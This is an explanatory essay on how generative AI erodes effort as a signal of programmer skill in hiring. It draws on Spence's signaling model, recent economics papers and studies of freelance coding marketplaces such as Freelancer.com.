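# How the loss of effort as a signal of skill changes hiring and evaluation in software engineering

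## What did effort tell employers about a programmer?

Companies that hire software engineers cannot see an applicant's skill in advance, so they infer it from signals such as a tailored application, a finished programming assignment, or a long public record of contributions to shared code. These used to take hours or years of work, and employers judged skill partly by that work. Generative AI, software that writes text and code on request, now produces many of them in minutes, so employers learn less from the finished product than they once did. The same is true for colleagues and for the people who run open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to.

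The software company Basecamp once gave 13 applicants for a senior post a take-home test, a programming assignment that candidates complete unsupervised within a time limit. They had a week to add a feature to an existing tool, which the company expected to take three to five hours, according to *Hiring programmers with a take-home test*, a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise. Jorge Manrubia, who got the job, submitted working code with system tests, performance tests and documentation. He admitted spending seven or eight hours on it.

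If that package had arrived in 2019, the reader could have inferred that, unless a friend had helped, the applicant understood the tool well enough to extend it, had spent most of a working day on the package, and had thought about the colleague who would later maintain the code. If an identical package arrived in 2026, the reader would know only that the applicant probably had access to an AI model and liked the result enough to send it. An applicant who directed the model expertly and one who never read its output can submit the same package. In Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, a hiring manager at the company, which makes AI research software, describes writing a new take-home challenge. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5, which "basically one-shot" it (solved it at the first attempt).

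### Why employers rely on indirect evidence

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer pays a known wage for an unknown amount of useful work, and may not find out how much for some time, because jobs take time to learn and contracts take time to end. Spence reasoned that the employer must therefore judge applicants by what is visible before hiring, such as education and previous jobs.

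Programmers are at most a partial exception, since another programmer can read their work but an employer who is hiring often can't see it. In *Top-tier this*, another post on the Basecamp blog, David argued that employers need not care where programmers trained, because they can look at the code "and know it". In its early days the company hired almost entirely people whose open-source code its managers had already seen. But plenty of good programmers have no time or wish to write open-source code. Most write code for employers who keep it private, and even applicants who could show that code would have trouble proving which parts of a team's work were theirs.

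Résumés and interviews are unreliable guides to a programmer's skill. Brown and Vaishampayan (2025) reviewed the research in *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* and found problems with both. Developers overstate their experience with fashionable technologies, and automated filters reject applicants whose résumés lack the right keyword. Interviewers set whiteboard puzzles that have little to do with the job. As a result, companies hire some people who cannot do the work and reject others who can. Their example of the second error is Max Howell, who wrote Homebrew, a tool that by their account over 90% of Google's engineers used. Google rejected him after he failed to invert a binary tree, a textbook exercise, on a whiteboard. Employers knew about these problems. The introduction to GitHub's *Making technical interviews better for everyone* (2022) describes puzzles, lengthy take-home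 assignments and a grueling number of interviews, after which managers still do not know who is a good fit.

### The work and the tools

Programmers save their work as commits, each a recorded, reversible change to a body of code. To propose adding a group of commits to a shared project, a programmer opens a pull request, which other programmers review before anyone merges it. A reviewer reads the change, perhaps runs it, and then approves it or asks for corrections. On an open-source project, a maintainer reviews and accepts changes. From time to time the project publishes a release, a version of the software for people to use.

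Some employers built their tests from the same parts. GitHub (2022) described a timed take-home test in which the candidate received a private copy of a small project and submitted a pull request. Software removed the candidate's name, and a GitHub engineer then passed or failed the code using a fixed scorecard. Candidates could use their own tools and look things up online, as they would at work.

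Michael Truell, co-founder of the coding-tool company Cursor, divides AI coding tools into three generations, according to Wallstreetcn's *The "Third Era" of AI Software Development Has Arrived* (2026). The first, autocomplete, suggests code while a developer types. The second consists of agents that write, edit and test code over many steps while a developer watches and corrects them. In the third, agents work alone on remote computers, often several at once, while the developer does something else. In Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era*, an interview from March 2026, a Cursor employee showed an agent that had spent half an hour on a change, tested it, and produced a pull request and a video of the feature working. By then, Cursor's customers were using agents more than autocomplete.

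Outside that one company, agents are common but not universal. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of more than 120,000 repositories (stores of project code) that put adoption of coding agents at 22% to 29% in February 2026. The generations of coding tools differ in how much human work goes into a pull request. Someone using autocomplete still guides the code every few lines, while someone using an agent that works alone may have contributed only a sentence of instructions, or a careful plan and an hour of checking. The pull request might not show which of these happened.

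### Three things effort can show

People who say that an application "shows effort" can mean that the applicant is diligent, interested in this particular job, or able. A diligent applicant checks their own work and finishes what they start. As an example of interest, *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of a freelance marketplace, describes a worker who is keen on a job and suited to it, and who writes a letter for that job when others send a generic one. The inference to ability is less direct. Able people find the same work easier, so a demanding piece of work is more likely to have come from an able person.

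Interest, diligence and ability often don't go together. A beginner desperate for a first job may have plenty of interest and diligence but not much ability. A very good engineer with other offers may send something correct but terse. Employers also rarely see the effort itself. Basecamp's reviewers saw a polished pull request, and the seven or eight hours it took are known only because Manrubia mentioned them. A slower programmer with a free week might have sent much the same thing after thirty hours.

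A time limit like GitHub's removes some of this ambiguity, at least for candidates who keep to it, because differences in their results then come mostly from what they can do in the same few hours. Without an effective limit, results also depend on how much spare time candidates have and how badly they want the job.

### Spence's model

Spence worked out when an employer can reliably infer ability from effort. He reserved the word "signal" for attributes that people can change at some cost, whether in money, time or unpleasantness, and his main case was education. He called attributes that people cannot choose, such as age, indices. An employer can use a signal to sort applicants only if it costs productive people less than unproductive ones. If it costs everyone the same, everyone facing the same wages makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

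In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. If employers believe that anyone with at least *y\** units of education belongs to the productive group, and pay accordingly, any *y\** between 1 and 2 will make that belief correct. In this example, education sorts workers without adding to their output.

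The same logic fits a programmer preparing for a job application. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant whom employers think skilled earns 40 more than one they think unskilled. An hour of preparation, such as polishing a project, is as bad as losing 1 in earnings for a skilled applicant and 3 for an unskilled one, who struggles with what the other does easily. Employers treat anyone who has visibly prepared for *h* hours as skilled. A skilled applicant prepares if *h* is less than 40, and an unskilled applicant prepares if 3*h* is less than 40, or *h* is less than about 13.3. If employers require between 13.3 and 40 hours, only skilled applicants prepare.

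| Hours required | Skilled applicant's net gain | Unskilled applicant's net gain | Who prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | both |
| 20 | 20 | −20 | skilled only |
| 50 | −10 | −110 | neither |

Economists call the middle row a separating outcome and the other two pooling outcomes, because everyone in them sends the same signal. The first row cannot last, because employers who pay the extra 40 to everyone who puts in ten hours will find that many of these people are not skilled, and will stop paying it. In Spence's model, employers' beliefs set wages, wages shape what applicants do, and employers confirm or correct their beliefs when they see how the people they hired perform. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that this process keeps confirming.

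A 14-hour requirement sorts applicants exactly as well as a 39-hour one, so the additional 25 hours are wasted, and skilled applicants are the ones who spend them. They can even end up worse off than with no requirement. If half of all applicants were skilled and employers couldn't tell which, everyone would earn the average premium of 20 without preparing, whereas a skilled applicant who has to prepare for 30 hours keeps only 10.

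Employers can also keep requiring an exercise that doesn't separate skilled applicants from unskilled ones. Suppose they assume that anyone who skips a five-hour exercise is unskilled, and that those who complete it are an ordinary mix worth the average premium of 20. The exercise costs an unskilled applicant 15 and a skilled one 5, so both complete it. Employers then see no evidence against their assumptions and keep the exercise. Spence pointed out that job requirements like this can be stable and serve no function.

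Effort separates skilled programmers from unskilled ones only if the work takes the unskilled longer and the employer's requirement falls in the right range. Long hours alone are not enough. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* takes the same condition from evolutionary biology, where a signal stays reliable only if it is harder for fakers to produce than for honest signalers. AI can change both how long the work takes and how much longer it takes the unskilled.

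### What was wrong with the old signal

Effort was a rather poor signal of a programmer's skill even before AI, though the model could easily give the impression that employers have lost a good one.

Effort was a noisy signal of a programmer's ability. Spence acknowledged that random variation in people's signaling costs would keep employers from telling applicants apart perfectly. For written applications to coding jobs before language models arrived, Galdin and Silbert estimated a correlation of 0.55 between how well a worker tailored an application and the worker's ability, which is useful to an employer but far from reliable. Coding interviews, for which candidates also prepare at length, may have been no more reliable. *Hiring is Broken*, by Behroozi, Parnin and Barik, cites an analysis of over a thousand practice interviews in which only about 20% of people performed consistently from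 one to the next. It also cites a Google study which found that four interviews were enough to predict, with 86% confidence, whether the company should hire someone. Predicting whether to hire someone is different from predicting how that person will then perform, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

The old signal also favoured people with free time. In the worked example, an hour of preparation might cost a skilled programmer with a full-time job and a small child 3, the same as it costs the unskilled applicant. That programmer stays away from a 20-hour requirement, and the employer wrongly concludes that they lack skill. An unskilled applicant with free evenings, for whom an hour costs only 1, gets through.

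Candidates have complained for years that hiring tests favour people with free time. In 2019 Behroozi and colleagues collected 46,115 comments about interviews from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and analysed the five busiest threads. The busiest was about "days of unpaid homework". Commenters said that algorithm puzzles favoured the young, recent graduates and people with a lot of free time. One, aged 51, could not spare the hours to study algorithms that rarely come up in real work. The site's readers are not representative of the profession (in older surveys 89% were under 40 and 95% were men), but if anything a young readership should complain less about tests that favour the young. *How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (2025) reports that a separate analysis of reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor found the same bias towards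 candidates with time and resources. In *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, Romaniuk (2026) adds a study of 16 computing students from minority groups, who named preparation time among the obstacles to getting a job. These are candidates' accounts, much of the evidence concerns interviews more than take-home assignments, and none of it measures how many good people employers lost. Still, the complaint is consistent across sources, and people with less free time have fewer hours to prepare.

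Readers of the Basecamp post argued about whether a week-long window for the exercise was fair. Manrubia replied that he had done it with a three-year-old at home, a full-time job and jet lag, and that the long window made this possible. One reader answered that the same window lets someone with no obligations put in forty hours. I think both were right, because the extra time that lets busy people take part also lets people with more free time work longer on the exercise.

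Neither hours nor volume of code was ever a good measure of quality. Basecamp's reviewers worried that Manrubia's submission was "borderline gold plated", and said it would have been as compelling without the extras. Several much smaller submissions could just as well have won. However, both people hired in the two rounds that the post describes, Manrubia and Nabeelah Ali, had spent about double the estimated time, as readers quickly noticed. Two hires are too few to show whether the extra hours helped. Ali used much of that time to rework and polish a solution that fitted on a single page, so a reviewer counting lines would have seen little sign of the work. Brown and Vaishampayan found few empirical studies of how well take-homes and other alternatives to the standard interview work when they surveyed the field in 2025, so there was little research to check such impressions against.

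## When does AI destroy a signal, and when does it sharpen one?

Work can become much easier and still separate skilled applicants from unskilled ones if employers ask for more of it. In the example above, the premium was 40 and an hour of work cost skilled applicants 1 and unskilled applicants 3, so requirements between 13.3 and 40 hours separated them. Suppose AI cuts the cost of each unit of work, meaning what used to take an hour, to a tenth for everyone. An employer who still asks for 20 units will get them from both groups, because 20 units now cost unskilled applicants only 6. Asking for 200 units separates the groups again, because that would cost unskilled applicants 60, more than the premium, but skilled applicants only 20. Any requirement between about 133 and 400 units works.

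Problems start when AI helps unskilled applicants more than skilled ones. The last column below assumes that employers set the lowest requirement that keeps unskilled applicants out.

| Cost per unit, skilled | Cost per unit, unskilled | Requirements that separate | Skilled applicant's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13.3 to 40 | 26.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 133 to 400 | 26.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 133 to 200 | 13.3 |
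| 0.2 | 0.2 | none | – |

The skilled applicant has to spend 40 divided by the ratio of the two costs. With a ratio of 3 that is 13.3, whatever each unit costs. With a ratio of 1.5 it is 26.7, and as the ratio approaches 1 the skilled applicant spends nearly the whole 40. When the costs are equal, no requirement can separate skilled applicants from unskilled ones. The loss therefore comes from the falling ratio, and lower costs alone do no harm as long as employers can keep raising the requirement.

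Skilled applicants often can't set themselves apart by submitting better work, because an assignment has a best possible answer. Suppose a flawless submission amounts to 100 units, and an unskilled applicant with AI can produce it with effort equivalent to 30 for a reward of 40. The reward exceeds the effort, so the unskilled applicant has reason to submit flawless work too. Coding tests have this limit, as a later section describes.

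### A higher bar for the able

Economists have found the same effect in fuller models. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), applicants choose whether to pay for AI help, and employers can't see who did. Because AI makes able applicants easier to imitate, they must produce more to stand out. The extra output can cost them more than AI saves, even when employers still judge everyone's ability correctly.

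In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), workers can buy finished output from AI companies and submit it as their own. Weaker workers buy, so stronger workers must show more to stay ahead. The strongest buy nothing and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than they did before AI. Who gains depends on whether the work has value beyond the assessment. If it has none, no worker gains from access to AI when employers can still rank everyone, and any overall gain goes to the companies that sell it. If the work is valuable and AI is cheap enough, everyone gains. A take-home test that the employer throws away looks like the first case, and a pull request that a project merges looks more like the second.

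### Adding noise

In the two-type example employers either identify skilled applicants perfectly or learn nothing. Real submissions also vary for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a bad night's sleep or a reviewer's taste. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that

signal = ability + AI's help + noise

where ability and noise are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Without AI, the correlation between signal and ability is 1/√2, or 0.71. If AI closes 80% of every gap in ability, someone who used to look one point better than a rival now looks 0.2 better, while the noise is as large as ever. The correlation falls to 0.2/√(0.2² + 1), or about 0.20. If AI doubles every gap, it rises to 2/√(2² + 1), or about 0.89.

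| AI's help | Correlation of signal and ability | Variation in ability left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the same for everyone | 0.71 | 50% |
| Closes 80% of every gap | 0.20 | 96% |
| Doubles every gap | 0.89 | 20% |
| Varies between people (variance 1), unrelated to ability | 0.58 | 67% |

The narrower gaps are harmful because the signal is noisy. Without noise, an employer could rank applicants by differences of 0.2 as reliably as by differences of 1. The last row is a separate problem. Some people are better at getting a good submission out of a model, and employers mistake this for ability. Cetemen and Ozdenoren point to earlier work by Frankel and Kartik, in which people differ in their skill at gaming a signal and observers learn less as a result. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's own model, everyone uses AI equally well, which helps explain why employers can still rank workers.

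The formula is a simplified version of the one in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026). In the paper's model, each applicant has a level of expertise and a personal boost from AI, and chooses how much effort to add. The employer sees only the finished pitch and pays according to the expertise they infer from it. The result depends on the covariance between expertise and boost, meaning how far applicants with more expertise also get more help from AI.

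They prove that AI makes employers more accurate on average only if this covariance is strongly positive or strongly negative, and less accurate in between. If it is strongly positive, AI widens the gap between experts and everyone else. If it is strongly negative, AI helps novices so much that a weak pitch becomes a sign of expertise, which the three economists think is unlikely in practice.

A slight advantage for experts is therefore not enough to make employers better off than they were without AI. One of the paper's charts uses a variance of 1 for expertise, 1 for noise and 2 for AI's help. With those values, employers do better only if the covariance between expertise and help exceeds about 0.62, a correlation of about 0.44. Below that, the random differences in how much AI helps people outweigh the experts' advantage.

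The models differ on what happens to effort. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, the strongest workers usually have to put in more. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, employers who trust a pitch less give it less weight, so applicants have less reason to work on it, and everyone's effort drops. Which model is closer to real hiring probably depends on how noisy the signal is, because extra effort is worth more to applicants who expect the employer to notice it.

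### Pitches written with ChatGPT

To find out which case applied, Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in the spring and summer of 2023 with participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. In the hiring half, each writer had worked in either data science or management consulting but pitched for a job in both, so the writers were bluffing in about half of the pitches. They wrote their pitches without ChatGPT, then could revise them with it. People with hiring experience each rated eight pitches, knowing which ones involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that the writer had worked in the field. In the investing half, entrepreneurs pitched retail and education businesses to people with investing experience. Across both halves, 801 evaluators made 6,440 evaluations of pitches by 343 writers.

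ChatGPT made the pitches slightly better and more alike. The average rating rose from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and the variance of the ratings fell from 1.58 to 1.45. Experts' pitches scored 0.18 points higher than non-experts' without ChatGPT and 0.13 points higher with it. On average, evaluators put the chance that a writer was an expert at 45% in both conditions (the true figure was about 50%). But *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports that evaluators were 4% to 9% less accurate, depending on the measure, at telling experts from non-experts when the writers used ChatGPT.

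The estimated covariance was −0.012, which is the case where AI narrows the gap, but the p-value was 0.072, so the true covariance could be zero. The estimate also averaged opposite results from two groups, with a covariance of −0.034 among writers from English-speaking countries and +0.056 among writers from other countries. In the latter group, evaluators' errors fell on one of the two measures of accuracy, while the other measure showed no clear difference between the groups. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people with limited English who know the field have the vocabulary to steer ChatGPT, while novices with limited English do not.

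In the headline figure, the 4% is a rise in evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% comes from the logarithm of their squared errors. The plain average of the squared errors rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. An evaluator who answered 50% for every pitch would have scored 0.25, which is better than the real evaluators did with or without ChatGPT. They did pick out experts slightly more often than chance, but their accuracy was already low without ChatGPT, so it had little room to fall.

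The sample is open to criticism too. When Benzell and Fradkin interviewed Cowgill about the paper in a podcast episode also titled *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Fradkin argued that no real expert in data science would take part for $12 an hour. Cowgill replied that the theory only needs some people to know more than others, and accepted that the experiment is a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that both cases can occur with the same tool, but its percentages are weak evidence about hiring engineers, since nobody in it wrote code or stood to get a job, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than today's models.

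### Which case is programming?

The evidence on programmers is mixed, apparently because studies measure different things. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) follows developers on GitHub who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Those who had previously made fewer commits added about 2.9 programming languages in the first period after adopting it, compared with about 2.2 for those who had made more. Two periods later the gains were smaller, but the less active group still gained more. Commit counts are a rough measure of ability, but an employer who counts the languages on a profile will now find less difference between these two groups.

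Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a larger study covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the more subject expertise a person brought to a session, the more work the agent did per instruction. *Who the Agent Rewards*, a summary of the same analysis, reports that about 15% of novice sessions reached a strict standard of verified success, against 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or expert. Anthropic sells the tool, and the ratings describe sessions, so some people may have looked expert because their session was going well. But the gap is large, and it fits the theory. Anyone can use an agent to add a fourth language to their profile, but finishing a hard task with an agent still takes someone who can see where it has gone wrong.

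If that is right, employers have some control over whether AI destroys or sharpens a signal. In the podcast, Cowgill suggested that AI so often seems to narrow the gap between candidates because many tests have a maximum score that too many people can nearly reach. A test with a higher maximum might let the best candidates use AI to pull further ahead. Fradkin gave the example of a take-home analysis for a data science job, where AI might improve the weakest reports while helping strong candidates get much closer to the best possible one.

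### What employers do when a signal fails

An employer who can no longer tell applicants apart may pay everyone the average, which was a premium of 20 in the worked example. Unskilled applicants gain the full 20. Skilled applicants who used to keep 26.7 are worse off, but those who had faced a needlessly long requirement are not. Vaccari likewise finds that treating everyone alike can be better overall if the effort saved outweighs the harm from misjudging people.

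Vaccari's model offers a reason why skilled applicants don't set themselves apart by sending something better. In the model, weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so they adopt it first. For a while, a weaker applicant with AI can then improve a submission with less effort than a skilled one working by hand. A slightly better submission therefore doesn't demonstrate skill, and a convincing one may take more effort than the extra 20 from being recognized would justify.

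Paying the average can also drive skilled applicants away. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are skilled, and 25 of those withdraw because they have other offers worth more than 20. Only 25 of the remaining 75 are skilled, so the average premium falls to 13.3, and more skilled applicants may leave.

When applicants set their own price, as freelancers do, employers who can't tell who is better have good reason to hire the cheapest. Able people who charge more then lose jobs to people willing to work for less. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a freelance market in which written applications no longer carried any information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers pay less but get weaker work more often.

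Employers can also turn to a different signal. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of a freelance marketplace, found that employers gave more weight to past work on the platform once AI could write the cover letters. It detected no effect on overall wages or the number of jobs filled, but those figures can stay the same while the jobs go to different people. The change favors workers with a record over newcomers who could once make up for a thin record with a good letter.

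The replacement signal can be worse than the old one. Cowgill and colleagues warn that employers may favour qualities that are still easy to measure but matter less for the job. They also ask whether employers will fall back on demographic characteristics, as happened in the United States after reforms barred them from asking applicants about criminal records. If they do, able people from groups that employers already doubt would lose the most.

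Evaluators' remaining option is to pay for their own test. In the ChatGPT experiment, they would pay an average of $39.37 for an outside check, such as a background investigation, when the writer had used ChatGPT, and $37.27 otherwise. In a follow-up survey, they most often preferred an interview for hiring.

Vaccari's model includes evidence of this kind, such as a supervised work trial, and assumes that ability makes more difference to the effort a trial takes than to the effort a written submission takes. Suppose each supervised hour, including preparation, takes a skilled applicant 1 point of effort and an unskilled one 4. Ten hours would keep the unskilled out (4 × 10 = 40) and take the skilled only 10 points. If the employer can supervise only four hours, these account for 16 of the 40 points, and a take-home test has to supply the other 24. With AI, each unit of the test takes a skilled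 applicant 0.2 points and an unskilled one 0.3, so the test must require 80 units. The skilled applicant then spends 4 + 16 = 20 points in all, compared with 26.7 without supervision.

Skilled applicants therefore gain from supervised tests, while unskilled ones lose the average premium they would get without them. The employer pays for the supervision. Vaccari notes that employers may test too much or too little because they weigh accuracy against their own costs and ignore what applicants spend. More testing can even leave employers knowing less if AI companies respond by designing and pricing their tools for weaker applicants instead of stronger ones.

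### What if employers want people who are good with AI?

All of this assumes that employers want people who would be good without AI. Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and note that employers may start to look for other qualities. If engineers use AI every day, a take-home test done with AI is a sample of the job, and it shouldn't matter who could have done it without AI.

The noisy-signal formula gives this objection some support. Suppose the employer cares about ability plus AI's help. If that help varies between people independently of ability, the signal's correlation with what the employer wants is 0.82, up from 0.71 before AI. If AI closes 80% of every gap between people, the correlation is still only 0.20, but people then perform more alike, so choosing the wrong person loses only a fifth as much performance as before.

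Both results depend on AI helping as much on the job as in the test, and there is reason to doubt that it does. A take-home test is usually short and says what to build. An engineer at work also has to find out what is needed, fit the change into a large body of code and notice when the model is wrong. If AI closes most of the gap between candidates on the test but little of it on the job, the test becomes a poor measure of skills that still differ almost as much as before.

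*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), which analysed experimental data on 667 people, suggests that solving problems with AI is partly a separate skill from solving them alone. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but had no such advantage on their own. An employer who bans AI from every test would not measure that skill.

Skill in computer science still predicts how well people build software with AI. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), 100 students built small web applications by describing them to an AI model, without seeing the code. Their scores correlated with their achievement in computer science (0.39) and their writing skill (0.29). Computer science achievement remained a significant predictor after the researchers controlled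 for general reasoning ability. But it accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores, so a conventional test would be a weak substitute for watching someone work with AI. Knowing how to program probably matters more in a large system than it did in these small applications.

The harder problem for the objection is that people with very different skills can produce good AI-assisted work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and looked for a pattern that suggests AI use, with more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among the majority of users, who had no link to the elite in-person contests that forbid AI, those who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly, by about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Users who had reached those contests showed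 no clear slowdown. Among recent entrants who reached the international collegiate finals, those who had shifted further towards the pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams.

Yao thinks some people use AI to practise while others use it instead of practising, and that qualifying rounds without AI admit mainly the first group. The data can't settle this, because Yao infers AI use from the pattern and the results are correlations. If Yao is right, an employer who needs someone to catch a model's mistakes could receive equally good take-home tests from both groups.

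## Do written applications still predict who is good at coding?

On Freelancer.com, a large freelance marketplace, programmers who tailored their applications used to be more likely to do the job well, but by 2024 a tailored application no longer predicted this. Two economists, Galdin and Silbert, found the change in the site's internal data. Employers on the site post short jobs, and workers answer with a price, called a bid, and a written proposal. The study covered about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew about 2.7 million applications. Bids ran from $30 to $250, and about half the jobs involved PHP, a language for building websites.

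A language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored each proposal by comparing it with its job post and answering nine questions with 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details, understood how hard the task was and offered a plan. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal that differed by less than 4% from another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

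They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and their application. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half and the median was 42 seconds. They had usable times for 60% of these applications and left out anything over 12 minutes. A minute or two is very little compared with a take-home test, but it could set an applicant apart because most people sent something close to a form letter. The median proposal scored 3.9 out of 18.

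### What employers paid for

Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for a worker who had tailored the proposal. Galdin and Silbert used click records to identify the applications each employer had probably seen, then compared them, controlling for reputation, country and how quickly the worker had found the job. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the proposal, about 3 points, improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. Nearly all of this effect came from tailoring, so employers were apparently not paying for good prose. One standard deviation on the tailoring questions was worth about $27, compared with about $7 on the general-quality questions.

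Employers had reason to value tailoring. Among 8,185 people hired before ChatGPT, each extra point for tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the worker would finish the job and get five stars. The true link may have been stronger, since an employer who hired someone with a poor proposal probably had some other reason to trust them.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
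|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the platform's AI writer) |
| Price cut worth as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in score when the same worker takes twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 (−0.24 with the AI writer) |
| Change in the chance of a five-star finish per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | none detected |

Proposal scores varied more in 2024 than before, but the differences were no longer much of a guide to workers' skill. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that workers submitted fastest tended to score highest.

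The time an applicant spent on an application predicted whether they would finish the job with a five-star rating almost as strongly in 2024 as it had before ChatGPT. Effort was therefore still associated with good work in this market, but employers, who had never been able to see that effort directly, could no longer infer it from the proposal.

The two periods being compared also differed in other ways. For example, the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after. But the timing points to AI. Until ChatGPT's release, 3 extra points raised a worker's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. The figure then started to fall, and it dropped to about 10% after Freelancer.com introduced its AI writer in April 2023. Employers still valued tailoring at $14.85 in 2024, although it no longer predicted a good result. They may have been slow to adjust, or they may have been picking up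 something that star ratings miss.

### How the model infers ability

None of this measures ability directly, so Galdin and Silbert inferred it with a model built on Spence's.

In the model, a worker who finds a job knows two things that the employer doesn't: their own ability, and the lowest pay for which they would do the job, called their cost. The worker picks a bid and an amount of effort that together maximize

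chance of being hired × (bid − cost) − cost of effort

Workers bear the cost of effort even if they don't get the job. As in Spence's model, the same effort costs more able workers less. The cost is effort² / (2 × e^ability), where e is about 2.72, so one more unit of ability cuts the cost of the same effort by 63%.

Effort and random noise then determine the proposal's score. The employer sees the score, the bid and traits such as reputation and country, and estimates ability from the score and the traits. The employer hires whoever has the best combination of estimated ability, bid and other traits, or hires nobody.

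The economists estimated ability by running this reasoning backwards. Their data showed how a worker's chance of being hired changed with their bid and effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker bids $120 for a job they would do for $60, and that one more minute on the proposal would raise their chance of being hired by 0.2 percentage points. That minute would add 0.002 × $60, or 12 cents, to their expected profit. If the worker stops there, another minute of effort must cost them about 12 cents. A worker who reaches that point after three minutes finds effort easier than one who reaches it after thirty seconds, so the model rates the first as more able. The economists inferred workers' costs of doing the job in a similar way, from how much of their chance of being hired they gave up by asking for more money.

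By this estimate, employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher, and $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. Before ChatGPT, the correlation between score and ability was 0.55. Traits that employers could see without reading the proposal, such as reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

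"Ability" here means whatever makes it easy for a worker to write a tailored proposal. That could be programming skill, but also fluent English, experience with that kind of job or wanting the work. It is somewhat reassuring that Galdin and Silbert's estimates of ability predict who finishes a job with a five-star rating, even among workers with similar reputations and bids. But they calculated ability from effort, and effort raises the score, so the model was bound to find a positive correlation between score and ability, and the data determined only how large it was.

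The 3% figure means that reputation was a weak predictor of the kind of ability that showed up in proposals. It doesn't mean that employers ignored reputation or were wrong to use it. The model counts the appeal of a good reputation separately, and other things equal, employers would pay about $87 more for someone in the top reputation group than for someone with no record on the platform.

### A simulated market without proposals

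Galdin and Silbert used these estimates to simulate the pre-ChatGPT market with proposals that carried no information, keeping the same workers, jobs and preferences. In this simulation, workers could compete only on price, and employers had to guess ability from reputation, country and how quickly a worker had found the job.

The hiring figures mentioned earlier come from this simulation, in which employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers with high costs lost the most. Employers hired them 24% less often because they could neither show their ability nor afford to undercut others. Since able workers tended to have somewhat higher costs (correlation 0.19), competition on price favored the less able.

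The average winning bid fell 5%, from $108 to $103. Workers as a group ended up 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. Employers gained slightly, by less than 1%, because lower prices made up for weaker hires. Total surplus, the combined gain to workers and employers, fell 1%, so the harm was mostly in who got the work.

These results come from a simulation based on pre-AI data, and nobody has observed a 19% fall in the hiring of able programmers. The simulation is an extreme case. Real employers still acted in 2024 as if proposals were of some use, and they can also message applicants with questions. The simulation also assumes that AI changes nothing else, such as how much freelancers differ in the quality of their work.

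Changes in the real market neither confirm nor refute the simulation. After ChatGPT, the share of posted jobs that led to a hire was 3% lower, and the completion rate was 1% lower. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop. But the average of all bids fell by almost the same proportion, and having twice as many applicants per job could lower prices without any loss of information.

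### One platform's AI writer

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye looked more closely at Freelancer.com's AI writer, which the platform launched without warning in April 2023. The tool wrote a proposal tailored to the job post in one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans had access, so the economists could compare how results changed for workers with and without access. Their data cover 5.5 million applications for jobs in PHP and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring more simply than Galdin and Silbert did, by how much the distinctive words in a proposal overlapped with those in the job post.

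Using the tool raised this overlap by about 1.4 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback, meaning that the employer opened a private chat, by 3.6 percentage points from a usual rate of 7%, an increase of 51%. The statistical evidence for the increase in callbacks is fairly weak, and the effect faded after two months. GPT-4 had come out five weeks before the tool, and the estimate is right only if GPT-4's own effect had settled by the time the tool launched. Applicants also compete for the same jobs, so part of the measured increase may reflect losses among workers without the tool. The estimates for actual hires were too imprecise to show whether the tool had an effect.

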